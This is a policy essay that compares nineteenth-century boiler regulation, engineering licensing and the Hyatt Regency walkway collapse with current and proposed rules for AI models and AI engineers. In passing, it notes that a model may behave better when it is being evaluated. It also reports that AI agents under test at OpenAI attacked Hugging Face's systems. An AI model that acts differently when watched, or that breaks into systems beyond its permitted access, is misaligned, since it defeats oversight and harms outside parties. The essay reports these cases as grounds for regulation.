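The worst explosion came in April 1865, thirteen years after the law. The *Sultana*, certified for 376 passengers, left Vicksburg with more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. A badly repaired boiler exploded near Memphis, and about 1,700 people died. The 1852 act prohibited dangerous boilers and carrying more passengers than the certificate allowed. But the penalty for overloading was only the fare plus ten dollars for each extra passenger, and someone had to sue to collect it.

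In 1871 Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, which strengthened enforcement. It extended inspection to steamers that carried no passengers, including the tugs and ferries the earlier act had exempted, and it required licences for captains and chief mates. An owner who sailed without making repairs that inspectors had ordered between annual inspections now faced a $500 penalty as well as liability for damage. The act also required an instrument, locked away from the crew, that recorded every time the pressure exceeded the limit.

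The supervising inspectors became a board that met in Washington every year under a supervising inspector-general. Its rules had "the force of law" once the Treasury secretary approved them, so experts could update many requirements without waiting for Congress or another disaster.

### Insurers and the boiler code

None of these acts covered boilers on land. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, no state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century.

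Insurers took on some of the inspection. In England, steam users set up an inspection association in 1855, a year after a disastrous explosion, and companies soon combined inspection with insurance. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* quotes an American company on one month in 1869, when it had 2,500 boilers under its care. Its inspectors found many serious defects, and it insured a boiler only after the owner had put it in good repair. Only one of the 2,500 boilers was damaged that month, and the damage was slight.

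An insurer's inspector, like the inspectors of 1838 and the private firms in Turkey, depends on the owner's fees. But the insurer pays if the boiler explodes, so a careless approval costs it money. The weakness of this arrangement is that an owner can go without insurance. According to Leveson, boiler explosions in 1905 killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, which explains only a small part of the gap.

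One of that year's explosions destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The New England Historical Society reports that inspectors had checked the inside of the boiler about a year earlier and the outside a month before. Accounts usually blame a crack hidden where two plates overlapped, which neither check would have revealed.

Massachusetts soon wrote its own boiler rules, other states wrote different ones, and manufacturers wanted a single standard. ASME formed a volunteer committee that included manufacturers and users, and in 1915 ASME published the first comprehensive boiler code, a book of 114 small pages. ASME wrote the text and governments made it binding, which is also how building codes work today.

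### What a boiler inspector could measure

Boiler regulation shows that rules can work before the science is settled. The 1852 act worked although, as Leveson notes, engineers did not understand how steam forms in a boiler until well after the middle of the century. Congress lacked a full theory of explosions, but it knew that pressure bursts boilers, and it could measure pressure in pounds and calculate how pressure strains a cylinder.

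Boiler inspectors also had a simple test, which was to fill the boiler with water under pressure. The water pressed on the iron much as steam would, and the inspector's presence could not affect the result. An evaluation of an AI model does not reliably reproduce the conditions of real use, and the model may behave better when it is being evaluated.

Boilers also failed often, and each failure did limited damage. ASME describes the consequences of the thousands of nineteenth-century explosions as "locally focused". Engineers could compare many cases, and a bad rule led to deaths but did not endanger the whole country. Leveson warned that computers might control systems in which even a few accidents would be disastrous. AI now has both kinds of failure. An airline's agent that issues wrong refunds does limited damage, as a leaking boiler does, but an agent that breaks into other companies'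 systems can cause harm far from where it runs.

Legislators have so far measured AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This is easy to count and, like a boiler's size, helps to identify the largest ones. But no one can calculate a safe limit for it, as engineers can for a boiler's pressure, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can behave very differently.

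### SB 1047 and the act of 1838

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor each year. The bill left technical details to a state agency and a new board. One argument against the bill is that this repeated the mistake of the 1838 steamboat act, which failed because Congress left the details of inspection to be settled later.

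The text of the 1838 act does not support this explanation. Congress gave nobody the job of settling the details. Each inspector formed his own opinion, and no later rule could correct it. The 1871 act let a board of experts write binding rules and created a lasting national inspection service. Leaving the details to a competent body with real authority was part of the solution.

SB 1047 resembled the 1838 act more closely in other ways. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a phrase about as precise as the 1838 act's "sound and fit for use", and the developer would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. No official would have had to approve a model before release.

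More precise wording would not have solved this on its own. Congress could write 110 pounds into the 1852 act because that number was related to a boiler's strength. SB 1047's precise thresholds, for computing power and training cost, only determined which models it covered, and a model had to exceed both. As computing became cheaper, large models would have cost less than $100 million to train and would no longer have been covered.

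Precise rules can also outlast the machines they were written for. In 1865 Britain limited road locomotives to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead carrying a red flag. Parliament had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the speed limits still applied to light motor cars in the 1890s.

### Who can refuse an AI model

A building official in Ohio can refuse approval at every stage, from plans to occupancy, without first winning a lawsuit. If the owner appeals, the building stays empty during the appeal. The official works for a public department, and the builder cannot replace the official with someone more lenient.

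Current AI laws and proposals seldom give anyone outside the company a comparable power before release:

| Law or proposal | Who checks | Against what | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer; the European Commission can run its own evaluations | General duties to assess and reduce risk, with a voluntary code of practice | The developer before release; the Commission can order a withdrawal afterwards |
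| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Usually the provider itself | Legal requirements, with technical standards still to come when the law passed | The provider before sale; national authorities afterwards |
| California's SB 53 | The developer and any outsiders it invites | The developer's own published safety framework | Only the developer |
| Independent verifiers, as in California's SB 813 of 2025 | A private body approved by the state | Standards that the body proposes and the state accepts | The verifier can refuse a certificate, but the developer may release without one |
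| Insurers | Auditors or the insurer | The insurer's standard | The insurer can refuse cover |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. It is as if each steamboat owner had chosen a working pressure, posted it in the cabin and risked a fine for exceeding it. This is still a stronger check than Senator Benton's question at the gangway, because outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct, but it is a weak one if the company promises little.

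The European Union is preparing official standards. Providers of high-risk systems who follow them will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. But the standards bodies missed their deadline in 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027. Congress avoided this kind of delay in 1852 by writing the boiler pressure limit and the test into the law itself. The EU could do the same only for requirements that someone already knows how to measure.

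US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2025 that would prohibit the release of very large models unless the developer takes part in a federal testing programme. The bill would not require a model to reach a particular score, a gap it shares with the 1838 act. One of the bills proposed after the attack on Hugging Face would go further and let federal authorities halt AI models.

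Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. An Ohio official who had to prove in court that a building was about to collapse would rarely stop one, and no one yet has a theory for proving the equivalent about a model.

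The timing of an inspection matters as much as the burden of proof. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test inside OpenAI, so an approval required only before public release would have come too late. Building inspectors visit before the work is covered up. An AI inspector would need access during training and internal testing, with authority to halt a run when no one can explain an alarm. Inspectors could use this power without knowing how to certify a model as safe, but they would need to understand the systems and have no stake in the companies that build them. Finding such people was already hard with steamboats.

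### Lawsuits and insurance in place of inspectors

Where nobody can refuse in advance, safety depends more on the threat of paying afterwards. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit avoids two problems of 1838 because the plaintiff is a state with its own lawyers and the defendant has money. But while a court judging a collapsed floor can ask whether the beam met the code, there is no comparable rule for containing an agent during a test. The two sides will therefore have to argue about what a careful developer would have done.

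SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. In *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co*, a New York court had to decide a similar question, whether a federal inspection was in itself a defence for the boat's owner. It observed that Congress's only aim had been to make passengers safer. A certificate that protects the owner can work against that aim if the test behind it is weak, because the owner then has less reason to fix what the inspector missed. A clean evaluation of an AI model is weak evidence of safety, so the defence would have given developers more protection than the certificate justified.

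Some insurers are beginning to copy the boiler companies' approach. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which combines outside audits with insurance. This suits agents like the airline's, whose mistakes are frequent enough to count and inexpensive enough to insure. Other insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

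A boiler insurer could spread its risk over 2,500 boilers because one explosion did not set off the others. Copies of an AI model have the same flaws, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. The worst harms would exceed what any insurer or developer could pay, so neither would bear the full cost of a mistaken approval.

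## How engineering licences work and why software did not adopt them

An engineering licence puts some of the consequences of a bad approval on one named person, who can lose the right to practise, whereas lawsuits and insurance mostly put them on a company.

### What a professional engineer's licence does

Each American state licenses its own engineers, but the steps are much the same everywhere. According to Building Design+Construction's *NSPE Proposes Licensing Changes*, a candidate completes a four-year accredited engineering degree, passes an exam on the fundamentals of engineering, works for four years as an engineer-in-training, and then passes a second exam on the practice of engineering. The candidate then becomes a professional engineer, or PE. *Professional Regulation*, a history by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), puts the number of PEs at more than 500,000,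 about 28 per cent of the country's engineers.

A licensed engineer has a duty to put public health and safety ahead of the wishes of a client or employer. A state board enforces this duty and can reprimand the engineer or suspend or revoke the licence. Penalties vary widely. In one case in the files of the Wisconsin Department of Regulation and Licensing, an engineer whose truss "would not support a reasonable live load" was suspended for 60 days.

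The licence gives one person the power to hold up a project, as the engineer of the office beam in Ohio could by withholding the seal. This power depends on both the licensing law, which limits who may use a seal, and the building law, which requires the department to reject drawings without one. If the department accepted unsealed drawings, the project could go ahead despite the engineer's refusal.

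The power is also limited because a building owner can look for another engineer, which a steamboat owner refused by the inspectors could not do. The main protection against this is that the second engineer would be taking the same personal risk.

### Bad maps and a school explosion

The federal government had licensed the engineers who ran steamboat engines since 1852, but no state licensed engineers who design things until Wyoming did in 1907. Wyoming passed its law in response to inaccurate maps rather than a collapse. Untrained people were submitting the maps with their water claims to Clarence Johnston, the state engineer, who had to supervise the distribution of water. ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* describes the applications as mining permit applications, but also attributes the problem to unqualified applicants. Johnston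 later reported a change "in the character of maps and plans" that reached his office.

The Texas legislature created an engineering licensing board in 1937, after a gas explosion that March destroyed a school in New London and killed nearly 300 students and teachers. According to SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, the cause was a faulty gas connection, and the public partly blamed poor engineering. Texas also began requiring gas companies to add a smell to natural gas so that people would notice leaks. That rule dealt with the danger directly, whereas the licensing law could help only if a better engineer would have prevented the leak.

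The Texas licence was also a weak filter for a long time. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors judged applicants on education and experience and did not require an exam until 1992. Montana, the last state to pass a licensing law, had done so 45 years earlier, in 1947.

### Why most engineers need no licence

Most American engineers can work without a licence because of the industrial exemption, which covers people who design products for the manufacturer that employs them. Texas introduced its version in 1965. According to the state board's history, industry was the main force behind it and considered the earlier requirement unnecessarily restrictive. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* finds exemptions of some kind in 53 states and territories.

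A reasonable argument for treating products differently is that a city can't easily judge the engineer who designs its one bridge, while a manufacturer makes thousands of copies of a product, can test them to destruction, and has to pay if they hurt people. The licence therefore matters most where someone sells engineering directly to the public.

Engineers disagree about the exemption. *Engineering registration and the law* (Fine, 1977) records that the board of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) called for abolishing it in 1977. The mechanical engineers' society supported the exemption (ASME, 2014), partly because licences did not transfer easily enough between states. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions*, last revised in 2023, recommends ending exemptions for engineers in charge of work that could affect public safety, a change that would benefit the licensed engineers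 NSPE represents.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a lobby holding between 1,500 and 2,000 people, and 114 people died. The hotel had been open for about a year. One walkway hung from the roof at fourth-floor level, and the other was directly below it at second-floor level.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traced the failure to the connections between the walkways and the steel rods that held them up. In the original drawings, six rods ran from the roof down through both walkways. Each walkway rested on hollow steel beams, and nuts and washers on the rods supported the beams from below.

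Each walkway was supposed to put up to 20.3 kips (20,300 pounds) on each of these rods. One nut under the second-floor beam and another under the fourth-floor beam each held up only the walkway on that floor, so each nut carried up to 20.3 kips. Only the part of the rod above both nuts carried the load of both walkways.

The steel fabricator, which made the parts, had trouble with this arrangement and proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod would end at the fourth-floor beam. The lower rod would hang from that beam, four inches further in, and carry the second-floor walkway. The weight of the lower walkway now passed through the fourth-floor beam, so the nut under that beam had to hold up both walkways. If two people are hanging from a rope by their hands and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the pull on the rope stays the same, but the upper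 person's hands have to support twice the weight.

| For each rod, in kips | As drawn | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load at the roof | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Design load on the fourth-floor connection | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Design load on the second-floor connection | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Strength expected of the fourth-floor connection under the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Its actual strength, estimated from tests | 20.5 | 18.6 |

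The expected strengths are the design loads multiplied by 1.67, the old safety factor of 5/3. As built, the connections had little more than a quarter of the strength they needed. The most heavily loaded connection carried about 18.9 kips from the weight of the walkways alone. The bureau estimated that at most 63 people were on the two walkways that evening and that they added no more than 2.5 kips to that load.

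The original drawings also broke the code, since their connections had only about 60 per cent of the expected strength. But each connection would have carried no more than about 11.5 kips that evening, so the walkways would have stayed up without the change. The bureau's figures also imply that a connection properly designed for the original arrangement, with a strength of 33.9 kips, could probably have held that evening's 21.4 kips even after the change.

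### How the engineers came to approve the change

The engineering firm, G.C.E., put its employee Daniel Duncan in charge of the structural work, and its president, Jack Gillum, sealed the drawings. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) describes what the two men did and failed to do.

Duncan testified that he had expected the fabricator to design the connections, which was common practice. His final drawings did not make this clear, and they left out some of the loads he had noted on his sketches. The fabricator assumed the engineer had already designed them. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) points out that either of them could have designed the connections, but neither did because the drawings were ambiguous.

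When the fabricator proposed the shorter rods, an architect asked Duncan whether the change was structurally sound. Duncan said it was, without doing the necessary calculations. A technician at his firm also asked about the rods, and Duncan replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's procedures required a detailed check of this type of connection, but nobody did one. The contractor, the engineers and the architect all stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed.

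The engineers had one more chance to catch the error after poor workmanship caused part of the lobby roof to fall during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole lobby, and Gillum promised that he would "personally look at every connection in the hotel". The firm then reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, although it had checked only the steel in the roof.

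Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in 1984. After 27 days of hearings and a 442-page decision, it revoked Gillum's and Duncan's licences and the firm's certificate. They appealed and lost. Gillum argued that he should not be held responsible for Duncan's failures. The court held that under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any plan for a project is responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attaches a sealed statement listing the documents he is not responsible for. Gillum had attached none. The legislature kept this option when it amended that section of the Missouri Revised Statutes in 2003.

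The engineers also argued that it was customary to leave such connections to the fabricator, but the court ruled that custom could not override the statute. It noted that the industrial exemption appeared to cover the fabricator's staff, who needed no licence and did not answer to the board. If the licensed engineer could pass responsibility to them, no licensed engineer would have been responsible for the connections.

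Under the ruling, discipline does not depend on a collapse. The engineers had breached their duty by the time the defective design went into the building, and the board could have acted then, but nobody outside the firm knew that the calculation was missing, so nobody asked it to. Duncan and Gillum could have refused to seal the design but saw no need to. Their seal made it easy to establish who was responsible after the collapse, but until then it gave the architect and the owner a reason to trust a design that no engineer had checked.

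### Whether licensing itself makes structures safer

The effect of licensing is hard to isolate because the states adopted it while they were also adopting codes and inspection, and every state now licenses engineers. The studies of houses in Florida measure only the effect of the building code, because Florida licensed engineers both before and after it changed the code.

Economists have mostly studied licensing's effects on work and pay. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2014), for example, analysed the labour market for civil, electrical and industrial engineers. Civil engineers are the most tightly regulated of the three, but labour-market data can't be used to determine whether licensing makes their bridges safer.

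Research on licensing in other occupations gives mixed results. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser licensing of dentists. Stricter rules raised the price of dental care, but recruits from the stricter states did not have better teeth. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online market for home repairs and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers. Kleiner and Evan Soltas found that licensing raises wages but reduces the number of people in an occupation.

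Midwife licensing is the best counterexample. American states and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that fewer mothers died in childbirth where the law required a licence. Licensing probably helps most when it first removes untrained people from dangerous work, and less when a state raises the requirements for people who are already competent. Wyoming was in the first situation in 1907 by Johnston's account, although he wrote the law he was praising and was describing maps.

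American aeroplanes are evidence that engineers can make very safe products without personal licences. The industrial exemption covers most of the people who design them, and a federal regulator certifies the aircraft instead. In support of licensing, NSPE cites the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which was operating under the industrial exemption when it exploded in 2010, and the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after non-engineers overruled the engineers.

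Challenger is the more persuasive example. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned against launching in the cold, but managers went ahead. If the law had required an engineer's signature for the launch, the engineers might have been able to stop it. The engineers at the Hyatt Regency had that power but had not noticed the danger. A licence seems most useful when an engineer knows about a danger and an employer wants to ignore it. It helps much less with dangers the engineer has missed, which is why Ohio also has inspectors. Even NSPE concedes that a licence doesn't guarantee safety.

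### Software in Texas and Canada

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The next year, the largest society of computer scientists, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), opposed licensing, which it considered premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In 2000 it left a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society to define software engineering as a profession, because the project had become too closely tied to licensing.

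John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had both served on an ACM task force on the subject, explained the objections to licensing software engineers in the ACM's magazine in 2002. The practical objection was that the professional engineer's first exam covers subjects such as mechanics and thermodynamics, which most programmers never study and few need. Their deeper objection was that there was no agreed body of knowledge that would enable someone to write safe software, so a licence would assure the public of a competence that no exam could establish.

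David Parnas, a computer scientist and licensed engineer in Ontario, supported licensing for software engineers. He thought the public already needed protection from incompetent developers, and that universities could teach the lasting principles of software design as they teach those of other engineering fields. He helped set up a software engineering degree at McMaster University.

Canada's system made it easier to license software engineers. The provincial engineering associations grant licences, and a graduate of an accredited engineering degree usually needs supervised experience and an exam on law and ethics, but no further technical exams. Once the country's accreditation board had approved degrees in software engineering, their graduates could get a licence without needing thermodynamics. But most Canadian programmers still work without a licence. The associations have often had to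 fight over who may use the title "engineer" instead, and in 2023 Alberta changed its law so that people could call themselves software engineers without a licence.

### An exam with 81 candidates

For years, Texas licensed experienced software engineers without an exam. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the state ended this practice in 2006, after which applicants had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering. The Texas board, NSPE and two IEEE organisations then worked with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the exams for all the states, to develop a software exam.

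The software engineering licensing exam began in 2013. It had 81 candidates in its first five annual sittings, and another 19 registered for the sixth. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in early 2018 it decided to discontinue this one after April 2019.

In April 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time. Naval architecture and marine engineering, a far smaller field, had 55 first-time candidates, and chemical engineering had 317. Aaron Collins, an associate dean of engineering at Mercer University, says the fundamentals exam is one obstacle, because many competent software engineers' backgrounds don't prepare them for it. Those who can pass it may still take the computer engineering exam, which includes some software.

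### Why courts don't treat programmers as professionals

A licence also affects lawsuits. When a patient sues a doctor for malpractice, the court compares the doctor with other competent doctors. This professional standard of care can be stricter than the ordinary duty to be reasonably careful, but it protects a doctor who followed accepted practice and still got a bad result.

American courts have mostly refused to apply professional negligence law to software. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018) reports that their usual reason is that programmers lack the marks of a profession, such as uniform training, the industry's own standards and a state licence. In a 2014 case between Monsanto and a software company, a federal court observed that Missouri generally limits professional negligence to fields with state licensing. The absence of licences, which was partly the software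 profession's own choice, therefore now shields programmers from the lawsuits that other professionals face.

There are exceptions. In 1986 an Indiana court compared custom software to a lawyer's advice rather than to an ordinary product such as soap. In 1989 a federal appeals court held a computer consultant to a professional standard because of the consultant's "superior knowledge and expertise". Other courts could follow these cases without waiting for software to be licensed as a profession. A widely used summary of American law applies a standard of skill to trades such as blacksmithing and plumbing as well as to professions.

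Tobey, a lawyer writing for technology companies, expected AI to push courts in this direction, because if a program replaces a doctor, the programmer may be the person closest to a fatal mistake. He also saw the new software exam as a sign that the field was maturing into a profession, but NCEES decided to end the exam the year his article appeared.

The legal scholar Bryan Choi argues in "Software as a Profession" (2020) that courts have used the wrong criteria to decide what counts as a profession. In his view, malpractice law is suited to work in which even careful people often get bad results, and software is like that because no amount of care removes every bug. Courts could therefore judge programmers against their peers whether or not a state licenses them. Chinmayi Sharma, who wants AI engineers to be licensed, notes that Choi does not recommend licensing. Choi also doubts that the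 professional standard would suit AI engineers yet, because their field is new and has no accepted practice for courts to compare them with.

### Which explanation fits

The lack of an agreed body of knowledge can't by itself explain why so few people took the software engineering exam. The exam's sponsors agreed on enough to write the questions. NCEES had also dropped its aeronautical exam earlier, even though aeronautics has well-established theory.

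Aeronautical and software engineers are also alike in that hardly anyone requires their seal. Software firms can usually rely on the industrial exemption, and no equivalent of a building department rejects unsealed code. Tim Miller of NCEES told NSPE that it's hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards aren't regulating the profession. Many chemical engineers work for exempt manufacturers, but some get a licence anyway, for consulting work or prestige. In software, there were only about 16 candidates a year, even with those motives.

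There is little sign that software companies had to fight the licensing exam. Industry had obtained its exemption from licensing in Texas in 1965, and an optional exam did not threaten that exemption. Employers do have an interest in keeping programmers unlicensed, since a licensed programmer could refuse to approve a release.

So the missing legal requirement best explains why so few people took the exam. Knight and Leveson's objection bears instead on whether a legislature should create that requirement. The exam showed that programmers' knowledge can be tested, but not that those who pass write safer software, and it gave engineers no calculation they could vouch for. With his seal, Gillum vouched for a connection whose strength an engineer could have calculated before anyone hung the walkways, though no one did.

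## Proposals to license AI engineers

Some lawyers and engineers want AI products to carry a licensed person's signature too. The legal scholar Sharma proposes the fullest scheme in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), attributing harmful AI to engineers who don't know how to build safer systems or whose employers tell them not to.

In 2020, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to help hospitals with COVID-19, some within four weeks. Researchers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for patients, but hospitals had already begun using them. Sharma argues that errors like these would be malpractice in a licensed profession.

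### How the licence would work

Sharma proposes that Congress create a single federal licensing board, because AI products easily cross state lines. Its members would include members of the public, and equal numbers of people who do and don't practise AI engineering. The board would first define AI engineering. Training a model clearly counts, but Sharma leaves the board to decide whether compiling the data and testing the model do too. The board could create several grades of licence, as medicine has done with nurse practitioners, who now do work that only doctors used to do.

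Candidates would need formal training in safety, security and ethics, which few AI degrees now require, and would have to prove their competence. Once licensed, they would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the American psychiatrists' manual of mental disorders, which thousands of experts spent six years drafting, testing in practice and opening to public criticism. Existing AI standards are much less developed than the manual.

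Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who, for example, never checked the training data for privacy violations. Penalties would range from a reprimand or fine to loss of the licence. Injured people could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never been customers, and no contract could remove that right. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

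The scheme also has a counterpart to the seal. Citing the Hyatt Regency collapse, Sharma proposes that whoever gives a product final approval should answer for all of it, from the choice of data to red-teaming (tests that try to make the system misbehave). Only people who build commercial products would need a licence. Engineers in research labs and contributors to open-source projects would be exempt, just as a scientist who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

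Licensing can also serve the interests of licence holders. Sharma accepts that doctors have used it to limit their numbers, and that state medical boards punish too few bad doctors, partly for lack of staff and money. Sharma proposes a well-funded board with open disciplinary proceedings, a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the standards, and antitrust law to strike down rules that only keep competitors out. Because doctors also persuaded legislatures to write lenient standards into statute, Sharma argues that Congress should let the board set the standards.

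These are sensible precautions against a profession that protects its members, but they do less about one that shares its employers' outlook. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for a few companies, so the board would have to recruit its experts from the firms whose products they would judge. The judges who appointed steamboat inspectors in 1838 had much the same problem.

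### Whether a licence would let engineers refuse

A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients a day if that would mean treating them badly. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, Sharma (2023) expects a licence to give AI engineers the same protection. An engineer could tell a manager that a faster schedule would leave no time for safety checks, and that skipping them would be malpractice for which the company would also be liable.

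Engineers have no such protection now. Warden's *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (September 2026) describes how an executive who wants to ship self-driving software with a deadly flaw can overrule the engineers who object. If one of them resigns, the executive can hire a replacement, and neither the executive nor the replacement faces any consequences.

With a licence, the new engineer would also be risking a career. This is the best argument for licensing individuals, but it depends on other rules, including a law against releasing a model without a signature. Ohio has a similar rule for buildings, which requires building departments to reject unsealed drawings. Sharma would restrict who may build commercial AI, but does not describe an office that would reject unsigned models.

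The other is a standard that forbids the release. Sharma gives the example of a profession that prohibits its members from publishing the parameters of highly capable models, which would mean Meta could not make its engineers publish them. A ban on a specific action is easy to apply, but most disagreements about a release are likely to be about whether the evidence of safety is good enough. Under malpractice law, an engineer who follows a minority view on that question is not negligent if responsible experts support it. Sharma counts this as an advantage because it leaves room for experiment in a young field. But it also lets a company replace an engineer who refuses to sign with one from a more permissive school of thought, who would risk very little by signing.

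Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that AI developers resemble doctors closely enough. AI developers lack four things that doctors have: a shared aim (the patient's health), long-established norms, tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, and boards and courts that can punish them. They have no patient whose interests come first, and managers press them to put the company's interests ahead of the public's.

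A code of ethics alone wouldn't make up for this. Mittelstadt cites a study which found that the code of the ACM, the computer scientists' society, had little effect on software engineers' decisions. He also cites a review of many studies, which found that codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Licensing would at least provide some enforcement, and he suggests starting with the developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. But he also wants attention to move from individuals to organisations, because developers "will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them".

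### Strict liability until the field matures

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks which liability standard courts should apply, whether or not AI engineers are licensed. Courts could apply ordinary negligence, which requires reasonable care, or the professional standard, which protects anyone who followed the field's customary practice. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

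Choi would reserve the professional standard for work that meets three tests. The work must depend on judgement because the science is inexact, it must sometimes have bad outcomes even when done competently, and society must need it anyway. AI development meets the first test for now, since developers choose many settings by trial and error. It also meets the second. In 2024 Choi thought it did not yet meet the third, because few people would suffer without AI as they would without doctors. He therefore favours strict liability for the time being.

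His precedent is aviation. In 1938 an influential summary of American law classed flying as ultrahazardous because pilots could not control aeroplanes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, crashes did serious harm, and flying was neither common nor essential. Aircraft makers and operators had to pay for crashes even when they had been careful. By 1951, as flying became safer and more common, this doctrine was disappearing.

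Choi expects AI to follow a similar course. Once it is an ordinary part of life, juries could apply reasonable care where experts agree on a baseline, and the professional standard where they can't. He thinks agreement is more likely for AI than for conventional software because AI developers make fewer decisions by hand and can measure errors more easily, although testing is "not yet a mature science". The third test has probably become easier to meet since he wrote, but wide use doesn't prove need. A draft bill from a House Democrat would keep up the pressure on developers by making it easier for injured people to sue them, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

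The choice of standard could matter a great deal to a company like OpenAI, as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains in a Jotwell review of Choi's article. OpenAI had identified many of the ways people could misuse its models and had taken precautions. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could decide that the precautions were inadequate, or that the company should have released the model less widely. Under the professional standard, OpenAI could answer that it did more than most of its competitors, in an industry with hardly any norms for responsible release. That standard would protect everyone who followed the industry's custom, even if the custom was weak. Crootof also warns that words such as "serious" and "essential" give judges a lot of discretion, and that an early ruling could be hard to undo.

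Sharma argues that AI engineering should become a profession because it is new and lacks agreed standards. This is a reply to Choi, whom Sharma reads as doubting the professional standard on those same grounds. Choi's *AI Malpractice* in fact treats disagreement among experts as a reason for the professional standard, but Sharma's argument still answers anyone who thinks AI engineering too immature to license. Licensing would make engineers pool their knowledge and write rules against the worst practices, though the rules would be crude at first. Medicine also began with low standards. In the mid-nineteenth century perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons who dropped their instruments picked them up and carried on. Licences, longer courses and harder exams then helped to drive out the untrained.

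The medical history supports this reply where people ignore existing knowledge, as the makers of the COVID-19 tools did, but supports it less where the knowledge is missing. Medical schools could teach bacteriology only after scientists had discovered that bacteria cause disease. When bloodletting was customary, a professional standard would have protected doctors who bled their patients. An AI profession could likewise agree on a bad way to test models.

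### Narrower licences and the bills in Congress

The National Society of Professional Engineers would base licensing on danger to the public instead of commercial sale. It says people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure, and it lists energy, water, healthcare, transport and infrastructure as critical fields. It also wants every upgrade to meet the same standard of care as the original launch, which is a good rule for products that change as often as AI models do.

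The test of direct impact works for software written to run a water plant, but less well for a frontier model, whose developer may not know that a customer has connected it to a plant. If the developer's influence counts as direct, nearly everyone who trains the model needs a licence. If it doesn't, the duty falls on the water company's engineer, who would have to vouch for the model without being able to examine how its developer trained it.

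In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022) compared nine policies and doubted that licensing was promising, rating the licensing or certification of developers as hard to introduce, unlikely to attract volunteers and of medium impact. Hadley rated audits before release and accountability afterwards as just as hard to introduce but higher in potential impact. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the doubts about volunteers rest largely on the software exam that only 81 people took. A compulsory licence would not need volunteers, and Hadley suggests that a narrow requirement, for particular roles or products, would probably have to come first.

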